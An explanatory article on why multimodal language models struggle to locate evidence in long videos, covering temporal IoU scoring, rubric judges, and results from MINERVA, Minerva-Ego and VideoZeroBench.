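# Temporal grounding as a persistent weakness of multimodal language models on long videos

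## What does it mean to tie a claim to a moment in a video?

Temporal grounding is the task of giving the start and end times of the part of a video that a query or claim refers to. People do this easily, as when someone tells a friend that the goal comes at 12:40. Video-language models are multimodal language models that take video, usually as sampled frames, together with text. They are much worse at temporal grounding than at describing what a video contains. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how to train such models for the task, describes this as a gap between "what" and "when".

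*MINERVA* (Nagrani, Menon and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,515 hand-written multiple-choice questions about videos that run from about two minutes to more than an hour and a half. One question is how many cars drive past outside while a man in a navy sweater vest speaks for the first time. A model that the paper does not name chose the correct answer, 11. But in its written steps, the model put the start of the man's speech at about 07:15 and reported 11 cars passing the window from that point on. The man first speaks from 00:05 to 00:48. A test that marks only final answers would count this response as correct, even though the footage that supports the answer is about seven minutes earlier than the time the model gave.

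The model could have produced that output in several ways. It might have guessed blindly, which would be right one time in five with five options. It might have taken its count from the opening frames and then written the wrong time next to it. Or it might have gotten the count from somewhere else and added the steps as plausible text. We can't tell from the written answer which of these happened, partly because of how video is fed into a language model.

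### From video file to written answer

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, so the video has to become one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Video Temporal Grounding with Multimodal Large Language Model*, describe the standard route, which goes roughly like this:

1. Software samples frames from the video, usually at even intervals. Passing on every frame would be far too much: twelve minutes at 25 frames per second is 18,000 pictures.
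2. A video encoder turns the sampled frames into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent what the frames show.
3. An adapter converts the visual tokens into the same numerical space that the language model uses for words.
4. The system joins the visual tokens to the tokens of the question, and the model generates its answer as text.

A model's frame budget is the largest number of frames it gets from one video, and budgets vary a good deal. *VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on videos averaging about eleven minutes. Most of the models received one frame per second up to a cap, which was 96 frames for GPT-5.6-Sol and 384 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The Gemini models received the full video with its audio. A cap of 96 frames is enough for about three frames per second of a half-minute clip, but less than one per second of a video longer than 96 seconds.

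None of this yet tells the model what time it is. A picture of a man beside a window looks the same at 00:05 and at 07:15, so the system has to supply the time separately. Nagrani and colleagues did this by placing timestamps between the frames. The Qwen3-VL models do something similar: as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains, a short text label such as "3.0 seconds" precedes each small chunk of video. (Other models carry time in other ways, and the choice affects accuracy.)

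Some systems also add a transcript of the speech. Nagrani and colleagues included one with a timestamp every five seconds, which gives the model another way to find a time without using the images. In another of their examples, the task is to add up all the numbers visible on an electrical connector when it first appears. It appears at 05:12, and the sum is 348.34. The model cited the transcript's mention of the connector at 05:13 and noted that the transcript did not list the numbers. It then added up a few digits that it treated as typical of the product, got 8, and chose 348.34 anyway. The time is off by one second and the answer is correct, but nothing indicates that the model read the numbers on the connector.

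Whatever its inputs, the model outputs times as text. It generates "07:15" by the same process as "navy sweater vest", and in the basic arrangement nothing checks the video to see whether the man is speaking at that time.

### Three tasks that involve giving a time

Researchers ask models for times in at least three settings, which differ in how much the model has to work out for itself.

The simplest task is locating a described event, also called moment retrieval. The model gets a video and a sentence describing the event, and returns the event's start and end times. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the sentence is about a person tidying up the floor, and the correct output is 34.6 to 54.0 seconds. Everyday requests often have this form. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Natural-Language Temporal Grounding in Hour-Long Videos is a Search Problem*, mention a student who wants to know when a lecturer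 first introduces backpropagation, and someone looking for the minute in a meeting when the group agreed on the budget.

Answering a question with its evidence span is harder. An evidence span is the stretch of video that contains what is needed to answer the question, and the question may not describe it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the question is why a boy in green bends down on a sofa. He wants a closer look at a baby, and the evidence runs from 24.5 to 27.9 seconds. The question mentions the bending but not the baby. The evidence can also be spread across several segments. Questions in the benchmark from *EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) have 2.27 evidence segments on average, and the model has to give the times of each segment and describe in words what happens in it.

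Such a pair can be scored in more than one way. Meng and colleagues pass a question only if the answer is right and the predicted times overlap the true ones well enough. Because they collect the answer and the times with separate prompts, a pass shows that the model can do both for the same question, but not that one line of reasoning produced both.

The car-counting failure is an example of a third setting, where the model writes a reasoning trace (the written steps by which a person or model reaches an answer) and attaches times to individual claims in it. The human-written traces that Nagrani and colleagues collected average 92 words and four timestamps. One of them answers a question about a physics lecture, which asks for the solution to the equation shown at 03:16, using the Moon's gravity as given in the video and setting d to 5. The annotator reads the value 1.62 at 02:26, finds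 the equation work equals force times distance at 03:16, and multiplies to get 8.1. The first two steps depend on particular moments in the video, but the multiplication doesn't, so it would be odd to demand a timestamp for it.

*Towards Temporal Compositional Reasoning in Long-Form Sports Videos* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines each step in a reasoning trace as a statement paired with the time that supports it, either an instant or a span. Its dataset has more than 50,000 of these step-level times for some 14,000 questions about sports videos, which are either highlight reels of around ten minutes or full games of around fifty minutes. Such a trace is more demanding than a single evidence span because an accurate time can still be attached to the wrong claim. Models also get little practice at producing one, because their training usually scores only the final answer. As *TimeThink*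 (2026) points out, this gives them little guidance on how to find and verify evidence along the way.

### Scoring a predicted span

The usual measure for spans is temporal intersection over union (IoU). It is the length of the overlap between the predicted and true spans divided by the total time covered by at least one of them, so it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (an exact match).

Suppose an event lasts from 100 to 109 seconds and a model predicts 103 to 115. The two spans share the six seconds from 103 to 109 and together cover the fifteen seconds from 100 to 115, so the temporal IoU is 6/15, or 0.40. A wider prediction of 90 to 120 seconds contains the whole event but scores lower, because nine seconds of overlap out of thirty seconds covered gives an IoU of 0.30. The table adds two predictions that miss the event.

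| Predicted span | Overlap with 100–109 s | Total time covered | Temporal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103–115 s | 6 s | 15 s | 0.40 |
| 90–120 s | 9 s | 30 s | 0.30 |
| 110–119 s | 0 s | 18 s | 0 |
| 2,500–2,509 s | 0 s | 18 s | 0 |

Benchmarks usually summarise these scores in two ways. mIoU is the average temporal IoU over all queries in a test. If the four rows were a model's answers to four queries, its mIoU would be 0.70/4, or about 0.18. R@0.3 is the share of queries for which the predicted span's temporal IoU is at least 0.3, and R@0.5 and R@0.7 are stricter versions. Seo and Kim give a score of zero to any output that contains no readable times.

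The 90–120 prediction has an IoU of exactly 0.30, and papers disagree about whether that counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.3. *TALL* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on the task, requires an IoU larger than the threshold, as do Meng and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also count an IoU equal to the threshold. R@0.3 for the four rows above is therefore 25% under the first rule and 50% under the second. In a test with thousands of queries the difference is probably slight, since few predictions have an IoU of exactly 0.30.

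A more serious problem is that the same threshold allows very different errors in seconds. If a prediction has exactly the right length but starts late, it reaches a temporal IoU of 0.3 for a nine-second event only when it is less than five seconds late. For a 36-second event, it can be about 19 seconds late. R@0.3 is therefore lenient for long events and rather strict for short ones, so it is risky to compare scores across datasets without checking event lengths.

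The measure also ignores how far a prediction is from the event when the two don't overlap. In the bottom two rows, one prediction starts a second after the event ends and the other is forty minutes away, yet both score zero. A viewer who followed the first would probably notice the event just before it, while the second would be useless. A low mIoU could come from search failures, where the model chooses the wrong region of a long video, or from boundary errors, where it finds the right region but misplaces the start or end.

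Some question-answering benchmarks replace IoU with intersection over prediction, which divides the overlap by the length of the predicted span alone. Wu and colleagues describe a common rule that accepts an answer as grounded if this figure is at least 0.5. The 103–115 prediction just passes, with 6/12. A prediction of 104–105 would score 1.0, although its temporal IoU is only 0.11. This variant favors short predictions that fall inside the event. That may be reasonable when the aim is to point a viewer to the right place, but it is less so when the aim is to show everything the answer depends on.

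### Short clips and hour-long footage

Temporal grounding predates multimodal language models. Before 2017, systems that located actions in video mostly worked from a fixed list of action names. Gao and colleagues proposed using ordinary sentences instead, so a query could describe a person running to the window and then looking out. To test this, they built Charades-STA from an existing collection of videos of everyday indoor activities. That collection had a written description of each video and timed activity labels, but no timed sentences. They split the descriptions into shorter sentences, matched keywords in each sentence to the activity labels, copied the labels' times, and had two co-authors check the results.

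Two further datasets became standard alongside it. *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2017) introduced ActivityNet Captions, which has 20,000 videos and 100,000 descriptions, each with its own start and end time. The paper was mainly about finding and describing every event in a video, but the timed descriptions also work as queries. *QVHighlights* (Lei, Berg and Bansal, 2021) collected over 10,000 YouTube videos, each with a free-form query that can match several separate moments, all marked in the dataset.

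All three datasets contain short videos in which the event takes up a good part of the running time. The table compares them with ExtremeWhenBench, an hour-scale benchmark that Seo and Kim released in 2026. It has 2,273 queries over 194 videos, the longest about nine hours. Lengths are averages, except for the nine-second event length, which is a median. The figures for the older datasets come from Wu and colleagues.

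| Dataset | Video length | Event length | Event as share of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA | 30 s | 8.1 s | about 27% |
| ActivityNet Captions | 2 min | 36.2 s | about 31% |
| QVHighlights | 2.5 min | 24.6 s | about 16% |
| ExtremeWhenBench | 75.7 min | 9 s | about 0.2% |

The last column matters because a program that ignored the query and always answered "the entire video" would get a temporal IoU equal to the event's share of the video. Its mIoU would be around 0.31 on ActivityNet Captions, but only about 0.002 at the hour scale.

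A model can receive every second of a 30-second clip, and the difficulty is in recognising the event and judging when it starts and ends. When the event lasts nine seconds in a 76-minute video, the model first has to find roughly where it occurs. Seo and Kim put the search space at about 153 times that of Charades-STA for events of similar length.

A sentence that picks out one moment in a half-minute video may fit a dozen moments in an hour-long one. Seo and Kim saw this when they tried an easy way to make long videos, padding Charades-STA clips with random footage. The mIoU of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, fell from 0.572 on the original clips to 0.247 on clips padded to ten minutes. In 47% of the 200 worst failures at that length, the model had picked a stretch of the padding, typically because another scene fitted a query like "a person walks through the doorway" just as well. Some of the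 drop is therefore arguably due to ambiguous queries rather than the model. Seo and Kim built their benchmark from naturally long videos instead, and checked that each query matched only one place.

"Long video" can refer to very different lengths. Videos average 11 minutes in one of the benchmarks above and 76 minutes in another, and a result at one length may not hold at the other.

A correct time is also more useful for checking an answer when the video is long. Given the span 00:05 to 00:48, a viewer can count the cars by watching 43 seconds. Given 07:15, the viewer goes to the wrong scene, finds some other number of cars or none, and cannot tell whether the answer is wrong or only the time. The viewer must then watch the whole video or accept the answer unchecked. Watching a short clip takes little time, but having to watch the recording of a long meeting defeats the purpose of asking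 a model. Huang and colleagues argue on these grounds that a reliable system should let people verify both the answer and where in the video it came from. Times for individual steps, like those Cao and colleagues collect, also let a reader check each claim separately and find the step where the reasoning went wrong.

A correct time tells the viewer where to look, however the model arrived at it, but it does not establish that the model's answer depended on that footage. In *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026) stress that even when the answer and the span are both right, the model may have taken the answer from other frames or from the wording of the question. They use the term "grounding reliance" for an answer's dependence on the cited footage. Measuring it requires experiments that remove that footage and check whether the answer changes.

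## What do rubric scores of models' reasoning show about timing?

A reasoning trace often cites several times, each for a different claim, and temporal IoU offers no obvious way to combine them into one score. Some researchers instead use a rubric, a short list of criteria that a person or another model applies to the whole trace. In May 2025, Nagrani and colleagues published MINERVA along with the rubric that later studies reuse. They concluded that models fail mainly on timing, with perception second. This fairly describes the traces that people scored for the paper, but timing doesn't clearly score lowest for stronger models and other kinds of video. The published scores also don't separate wrong times from missing ones.

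### Questions with human reasoning traces

MINERVA's questions cover 223 videos, averaging 12 minutes, that include short films, sports, board games, lectures, cooking and travel. The annotators were native English speakers with graduate degrees. Every question had to require at least two skills, such as counting and reading on-screen text, and the instructions ruled out questions that could be answered from a few frames or the speech alone.

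Nearly all the human traces (99.6%) contain timestamps, so a grader can check a model's times against them. One question about a basketball game asks how many times the ball changes hands on the play that takes a team to 52 points. The annotator places the play at 07:07 to 07:19, gives a time for each of three changes of possession, and puts the basket at 07:16.

Text alone isn't enough to do well on this benchmark. Four language models given only the questions and answer options got 19% to 23% right (chance is 20%). Adding transcripts raised the best of them to 29%. People got 92.5%, and the best model in the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking mode on, got 66.2%.

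### What people found in 400 traces

Nagrani and colleagues built the rubric by reading the outputs of a range of models and sorting the errors into four kinds, which became the criteria. On each criterion, a grader gives a trace 0 for not meeting it at all, 1 for meeting it partially and 2 for meeting it completely. The researchers then rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1. They also tried finer grading scales, but neither people nor models could apply them consistently.

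Human raters scored two model outputs for each of 200 randomly chosen questions. The outputs came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. The raters could see the human trace, so they could compare times without watching the whole video. The table gives their average scores, followed by those of an automatic judge on the same traces. The figures in brackets are the judge's correlations with the human scores, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and spacing and 0 means no linear relationship.

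| Criterion | What the grader checks | People | Judge without human trace | Judge with human trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Does the trace give a time range for each piece of information, and are the ranges accurate? | 0.440 | 0.711 (0.56) | 0.434 (0.79) |
| Perception | Does it get right what the video shows and says? | 0.625 | 0.684 (0.45) | 0.484 (0.59) |
| Completeness | Does it include every step? | 0.725 | 0.871 (0.07) | 0.748 (0.24) |
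| Logic | Does the reasoning follow from what the model perceived, even if it perceived wrongly? | 0.770 | 0.920 (0.21) | 0.848 (0.17) |

A score of 0.440 is an average of 0.88 out of 2 on the original scale, a little below "partially fulfills". The gap of 0.185 between timing and perception is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance in which 400 traces were sampled. But these averages pool the three models, so the human scores don't show whether all three were weak on timing or one of them pulled the average down.

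### An automatic judge needs the true times

People can't grade traces from many models on 1,515 questions at a reasonable cost, so Nagrani and colleagues also built MiRA (MINERVA Reasoning Assessment), in which a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, does the grading. Its prompt contains the question, the correct answer, the human trace, the trace to be graded, the four criteria and some graded examples. It scores the trace 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. For comparison, they also ran a version without the human trace or the graded examples, which also contain human traces.

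That second version scored timing far too high, at 0.711 compared with the raters' 0.440. Without the true times, a judge can detect that a trace contains many timestamps but has little basis for rejecting any of them. Using that version's scores would also have changed the paper's conclusion, because perception is the lowest of them. Grading timing with a language model therefore requires annotated times, which are expensive to collect for long videos.

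With the human trace, the judge's average for timing almost equals the raters' average, and the correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.79. A correlation of 0.79 means that the judge's scores account for about 62% of the variation in the human ones. (Some of the improvement may come from the graded examples rather than the human trace, because the two versions differ in both.)

The judge does worse on the other criteria. Its scores for logic and completeness barely track those of human raters, and it scores perception an average of 0.14 lower than they do on the same traces. This affects every comparison between criteria that uses MiRA. The judge scores timing only 0.05 below perception, while human raters score it 0.185 below.

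### Missing times and wrong times get the same score

The timing criterion combines two checks in one score, so a zero can mean that the model cited the wrong moment or that it cited none.

The graded examples in MiRA's prompt show that a response can get full marks for timing without locating anything, or zero after correctly describing the right event. In one example, the question is how many passes a hockey team made before its first goal. The sample response correctly describes three passes but gives no times, so it gets 2 for perception, logic and completeness, and 0 for timing. In another, the question is how many hearts are visible on a building at 00:37. The sample response counts five hearts instead of nine, but gets 2 for timing because it repeats the 00:37 from the question.

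Both kinds of failure occur in the traces in Nagrani and colleagues' appendix. For five questions, the appendix includes one trace from Qwen2.5-VL and one from InternVideo2.5, two open models that both chose the correct answer. Four of the InternVideo2.5 traces contain no times. The fifth places a poker player's cards at 20 to 25 seconds, but they appear at 04:30. For a question about goalkeepers' saves, Qwen2.5-VL listed saves at 00:25, 00:47, 01:15, 01:58 and 02:09. The annotator listed six, at 00:16, 00:23, 00:25, 01:01, 01:37 and 02:05. Qwen2.5-VL still answered six, by adding one more save without a time.

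Poor timing did not harm the answer in those cases, but it apparently did in another, where the question was what happens after a wrestling announcer reveals the reward for winning a match. The crowd boos after the announcement at 02:15, but Qwen2.5-VL placed the announcement at about 03:04 and answered that the wrestlers started to fight.

Nagrani and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common each failure is, and the paper doesn't count zeros by cause. InternVideo2.5's timing score of 0.16 on the full benchmark, for example, could mean that it gave perfect times in 16% of its traces and none in the rest, or that it gave times in every trace and was right in 16% of them. A better prompt might fix most of the problem in the first case but would not in the second.

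### Telling the model about the rubric

A comparison of prompts gives some indirect evidence about times missing from models' reasoning. Nagrani and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 256 frames per video and a transcript. It answered 46.5% of the questions correctly when the prompt asked only for the answer, and 51.2% when it also asked for reasoning. Adding the four criteria to the prompt raised accuracy to 53.5% and the average MiRA score across the criteria from 0.65 to 0.75.

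The last gain in accuracy is about 34 more correct answers out of 1,515. The paper gives no error bars, so some of the gain may be chance. The rise in MiRA is larger but harder to interpret, because the prompt tells the model that graders will check whether it gave time ranges. A model could score higher just by adding times it would otherwise have left out.

A rise of 0.10 in the average of the four criteria is a total rise of 0.40. If all of it came from timing, the timing score would have risen from about 0.35 to 0.75 with the same model, frames and videos. This is the largest possible rise, assuming no other criterion got worse. The paper reports only the average for this test, so the actual rise could be much smaller.

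### Eight models on the full benchmark

Nagrani and colleagues then ran MiRA, with the human traces, on the outputs of eight models for all 1,515 questions.

| Model | Answers correct | Perception | Timing | Logic | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (open) | 35.1% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| VideoLLaMA3 (open) | 35.9% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| InternVideo2.5 (open) | 35.2% | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
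| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 31.3% | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI o1 | 43.5% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.3% | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.5% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Timing is the lowest score only for the three open models. It ties with perception for o1 and is higher than perception for the other four proprietary models. So the paper's main finding doesn't directly apply to the stronger models in its appendix.

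But the judge underrated perception by 0.14 in the human-scored sample. If it did the same for every model, correcting for this would put timing last again for all five proprietary models, with a gap of about 0.14 for o1 and close to zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The correction is rough, because the 0.14 comes from a mix of three models and may not apply to the others. Still, it is big enough that we can't tell from the table which of the two criteria is weaker for proprietary models.

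Timing scores also vary much more between models than perception scores do, ranging from 0.10 to 0.75, and they don't follow accuracy closely. The three open models are within a point of each other on answer accuracy, yet Qwen2.5-VL's timing score is more than twice that of either of the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 answered fewer questions correctly than any of them but scored 0.55 on timing, although it received only 64 frames per video. VideoLLaMA3 and InternVideo2.5 also have very low completeness scores, which fits with the short traces in the appendix. I expect omission to explain a large part of their low timing scores.

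The timing scores in this table also don't match the judge scores for the human-scored sample. The three models in that sample average 0.60 for timing on the full benchmark, but the same kind of judge gave an average of 0.434 on the sample's 400 traces. Even if all the traces had come from Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o, the average should have been about 0.53. For the other three criteria, the two sets of averages are within about 0.05 of each other.

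The prompt may explain the drop in timing scores. For the full benchmark, Nagrani and colleagues used the prompt that had worked best, which included the rubric, but they don't state which prompt produced the 400 traces. If that prompt didn't mention times, the models would have left out more of them, lowering the timing score while the other scores stayed about the same. The human result would then describe how models reason when they aren't asked for times. That is worth knowing, since most users don't ask, but it wouldn't establish that models are unable to find the right moment.

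*Active Video Perception* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added scores for two more systems on the same benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.60 for perception and 0.62 for timing. The paper's own method is a form of agentic video search, in which the model chooses over several steps which parts of a video to inspect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, it got 0.62 for perception and 0.82 for timing, and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 65.6%. The method records a start and end time for every piece of evidence, so its traces should rarely lack times. That format alone could account for some of the 0.20 gain in timing.

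Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.62 for timing, below the 0.75 of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though the older model answered fewer questions correctly. The older model received a timestamped transcript and a prompt containing the rubric, whereas Wang and colleagues gave their systems no transcript. Differences in timing scores across papers can therefore reflect the inputs and the prompt as much as the model.

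### First-person videos reverse the order

A year after MINERVA, some of the same researchers applied the rubric to first-person footage in *Minerva-Ego* (Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,160 questions about 156 kitchen videos, filmed by the person cooking with a head-mounted camera. The videos average 20 minutes, and the longest lasts 75. The human traces are denser than MINERVA's, averaging 122 words and 6.3 timestamps. The videos contain no speech, so models can't get times from a transcript.

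Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40.1% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 37.6%, each with 64 frames per video, while people answered 91.8%. The researchers scored the reasoning traces of four models with MiRA, this time using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Logic and completeness again scored high, but perception scored lowest, below timing.

In one example, GPT-5 got the timing about right but misperceived the event. Asked why a green and white mat moved, it cited a vacuum cleaner near the mat at 00:50 and answered that the vacuum had pulled it. The mat actually moved at 00:48 because the user picked it up. In another example, Claude Sonnet 4 got both the timing and the perception wrong. It reported one lemon being grated, at 05:24 and 05:48, while the annotator found two, starting at 02:57 and 04:17.

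Several features of the benchmark may lower perception scores. Its questions are often about small objects and quick hand movements, and 64 frames from a 20-minute video are about 19 seconds apart, so they can easily miss someone picking up a spoon. The models' traces also mentioned only 20% to 50% of the objects in the human traces. The low perception score doesn't imply that timing was good.

The judge's scores are a concern here too, because Minerva-Ego has no human scores for its traces, and on MINERVA the judge scored this same criterion too low. Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5 as the judge and got the same ranking of models, which makes it less likely that a Gemini judge was favoring Gemini models. Both judges could still be scoring perception too low relative to timing.

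Another experiment in the paper measures, without a judge, how much accuracy improves when the model gets help. With 256 evenly spaced frames, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.5% of the questions correctly. When the researchers used the human annotations to find frames that showed the objects relevant to a question, and filled the frame budget with those first, accuracy rose to 47.4%. Writing the names of the relevant objects on the evenly spaced frames instead raised it to 47.1%. Combining both kinds of help and circling the objects raised it to 50.3%.

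Hints about when to look and hints about what to look at each raised the model's score by roughly three points. People still score more than 40 points higher. The comparison between the two kinds of hint isn't exact, because a frame can show the relevant object at the wrong moment, so choosing frames this way gives the model less than the full evidence span. It still gives better evidence than the rubric scores do that poor timing and poor perception both cause wrong answers. The gains were smaller when an object detector supplied the hints instead of human annotators. The model then scored 46.5% with frame selection alone and 47.0% when object names were added.

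### Agreement as a single judgment

Rubric scores by criterion are scarce for the newest models. *VLX-VR* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gathers evidence from a video over several steps and stores it in a memory. The model got 78.8% on MINERVA, compared with 70.7% for Seed2.1 Pro and 68.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Among its correct answers, 96.2% of the traces were consistent with the human trace and the evidence it describes, but the paper did not score the traces on the four criteria.

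This figure is much higher than the timing score of 0.44, but the two measure different things. Li and colleagues don't explain who or what judged consistency, or how close the times had to be. They also excluded wrong answers, whose traces are presumably worse. The model was also trained, in part, to produce a high figure, because its training objective included agreement with reference traces.

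One of the reported successes shows why the missing tolerance matters. The question concerns the moment when the orange player takes all of Australia in a 95-minute video of the board game Risk. VLX-VR places this at 712 to 713 seconds (11:52 to 11:53), while the human trace places it at 12:11, about 18 seconds later. Both then count 27 troops in ten green territories and reach the correct average of 2.7. An 18-second error is small when locating a moment in a 95-minute recording, but for a nine-second event it would leave no overlap between the predicted and actual intervals, giving a temporal IoU of zero.

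A failed case shows the reverse, with accurate times and a wrong answer. The question is how some letters added to a word in a Scrabble game change color. VLX-VR found the same segment as the annotator, 03:06 to 03:38, and placed the change to green at about 185 seconds, which matches the human trace. But it answered with a later change to red, which was not the change the question was about.

### Rubrics that treat timing differently

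*A Benchmark and Agentic Framework for Omni-Modal Reasoning and Tool Use* (Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues, 2025) presents LongShOTBench, which has 3,092 open-ended questions about 157 videos averaging 45 minutes. Each question has its own rubric of up to five criteria. A language model wrote the rubrics, and human annotators checked them. Most criteria are facts that the answer must contain, and the rest are penalties for mistakes.

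The standard penalty for timing covers "incorrect timing or sequence of events". It is optional, and it treats a wrong timestamp and a wrong order of events as the same mistake. An answer that mentions no times can't trigger it, so omitting them lowers the score only if the rubric for that question requires a time. On MINERVA, the same answer would get a zero for timing. A model that rarely cites times could therefore look worse on MINERVA than on the other benchmark.

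Kurpath and colleagues also report results by task. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.2% on temporal understanding, close to its 41.8% on event understanding and 43.6% on recognizing people and objects. The temporal tasks include judging durations and putting events in order, so the 41.2% doesn't measure how well the model locates evidence.

The more recent *OneSearch-VL* (2026) also combines timing with other kinds of visual grounding in one score. It describes an agent that researches questions about images and videos, and grades the agent's steps with a rubric that includes a visual grounding criterion. For this criterion, a judge gives a single score for whether the agent identified the objects, image regions or video moments that the question required. An agent that recognized the right person at the wrong time could score about the same as one that found the right time but the wrong person.

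*Towards Multimodal Lifelong Understanding* (2026) presents a benchmark that scores answers and times separately. A language model grades the answer against a rubric of required facts. In response to a separate prompt, the system gives time intervals in seconds, which a program compares with the annotated ones. The judge therefore plays no part in scoring times, and the required output format makes missing times easy to detect and count. However, as with the separate prompts that Meng and colleagues use, the intervals may not be the moments on which the system based its answer.

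## Can models that answer correctly point to the evidence?

Models often can't point to the evidence for their correct answers, at least on videos of around eleven minutes. Meng and colleagues scored answers and evidence times separately on their benchmark, VideoZeroBench. The best of the 19 models they tested, Gemini-3.7-Flash, gave an accurate time for 57% of the questions it answered correctly. The figure was 34% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 94% for people, who were tested on a smaller sample. The models also got most of the questions wrong, and giving them the correct times fixed only some of those errors.

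### How VideoZeroBench scores answers and times

The benchmark has 500 questions about 138 videos from YouTube and Bilibili. The videos run from 30 seconds to 51 minutes and average 667 seconds. Every answer is a number, a word or a short fixed phrase, so a program can score it without a language model as judge.

The questions are deliberately hard. One requires counting the empty chairs in a counseling room, and another depends on a jersey number visible only briefly during a tackle. For 216 of the questions, the model has to find a single frame that contains all the information it needs.

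The annotators got captions and question ideas from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could also query Gemini models as they worked to learn what those models got wrong. This may have made the questions somewhat harder for Gemini than for its competitors. Reviewers then rewatched the videos and discarded 108 of 608 candidate questions.

The five levels of the benchmark reuse the same questions:

| Level | What the model receives | What counts as a pass |
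|---|---|---|
| 1 | Video, question, times of the evidence, positions of key objects | Correct answer |
| 2 | Video, question, times of the evidence | Correct answer |
| 3 | Video and question | Correct answer |
| 4 | Video and question | Correct answer, and temporal IoU above 0.3 |
| 5 | Video and question, plus the times of key frames when the model has to draw boxes | Level 4 pass, and boxes around the key objects that overlap the true ones by more than 0.3 |

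Level 4 is the main test of timing. Its formula is

$$\text{Accuracy}_{4} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i \in T} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{tIoU}_i > 0.3]$$

Here T is the set of 442 questions with annotated times, ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct answer and tIoU is temporal intersection over union. Each bracketed term equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a question adds to the score only when the model gets both the answer and the time right.

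The answer and the times come from separate prompts, and a model might conceivably do better if it worked them out together. Meng and colleagues checked this on 100 random questions by asking for both in one response. Level 4 accuracy went from 10% to 7% for Gemini-3-Pro, from 9% to 7% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 3% to 2% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Those are differences of one to three questions, too few to show that joint prompting is worse. But there is no sign that separate prompts hold the models back. (They didn't run this test on Gemini-3.7-Flash or GPT-5.6-Sol.)

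### How often correct answers come with accurate times

The table gives results for the proprietary models, the two best open models and people. The last column is Level 4 accuracy divided by Level 3 accuracy.

| Model | Input | Correct answers (Level 3) | mIoU | Correct answers with accurate times (Level 4) | Level 4 ÷ Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | video and audio | 24.8% | 42.9% | 14.2% | 57% |
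| Gemini-3-Pro | video and audio | 17.0% | 32.0% | 8.0% | 47% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | video and audio | 16.4% | 31.4% | 7.2% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | video and audio | 11.4% | 27.9% | 5.4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | up to 96 frames | 18.8% | 23.1% | 6.4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | up to 96 frames | 8.0% | 21.9% | 1.8% | 23% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | up to 160 frames | 10.6% | 25.3% | 3.8% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | up to 384 frames | 9.6% | 19.6% | 3.4% | 35% |
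| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | up to 250 frames | 10.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| People (50 questions) | video and audio | 67.6% | 74.2% | 63.5% | 94% |

Gemini-3.7-Flash answered 124 questions correctly and gave accurate times for 71 of them (57%). Some of the other 53 could not have passed Level 4, because 58 questions in the benchmark have no annotated times and automatically fail it. Excluding those 58 raises the model's Level 4 accuracy from 14.2% to 16.1%. If the model answered them about as well as the rest, they account for roughly 14 of its 124 correct answers, and the share of correct answers with accurate times rises to about 65%. The same correction raises GPT-5.6-Sol's figure from 34% to about 39%.

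The human figures come from 20 participants who had not worked on the benchmark. They could replay the videos and typically took about an hour to answer ten questions. Their 50 questions may be slightly easier than the full set, since Gemini-3-Pro got 22.0% of them right compared with 17.0% overall, but this difference is small compared with the gap between people and models.

Models may answer some questions correctly without using evidence from the video. Gemini-3-Pro answered 34 questions (6.8%) correctly without images or sound. With the full video, it answered 85 correctly but failed to give an accurate time for 45 of them. About ten of those 45 questions probably had no annotated times, which leaves 35, nearly the same number as it answered correctly without the video. Meng and colleagues don't report whether these are the same questions, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, guesses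 and general knowledge could explain many of the model's correct answers that lacked accurate times. The problem is worse for small open models such as Qwen3-VL-4B, which got 7.8% with the video, only a point more than Gemini-3-Pro got without it.

A predicted time can also fail because its span is too wide. One annotated event lasts 0.04 seconds, which is a single frame at 25 frames per second. A prediction of 135 to 137 seconds contains the event but has a temporal IoU of 2%. A span containing the event would have to be shorter than about 0.13 seconds to pass, which is practically impossible for a model that receives one frame per second.

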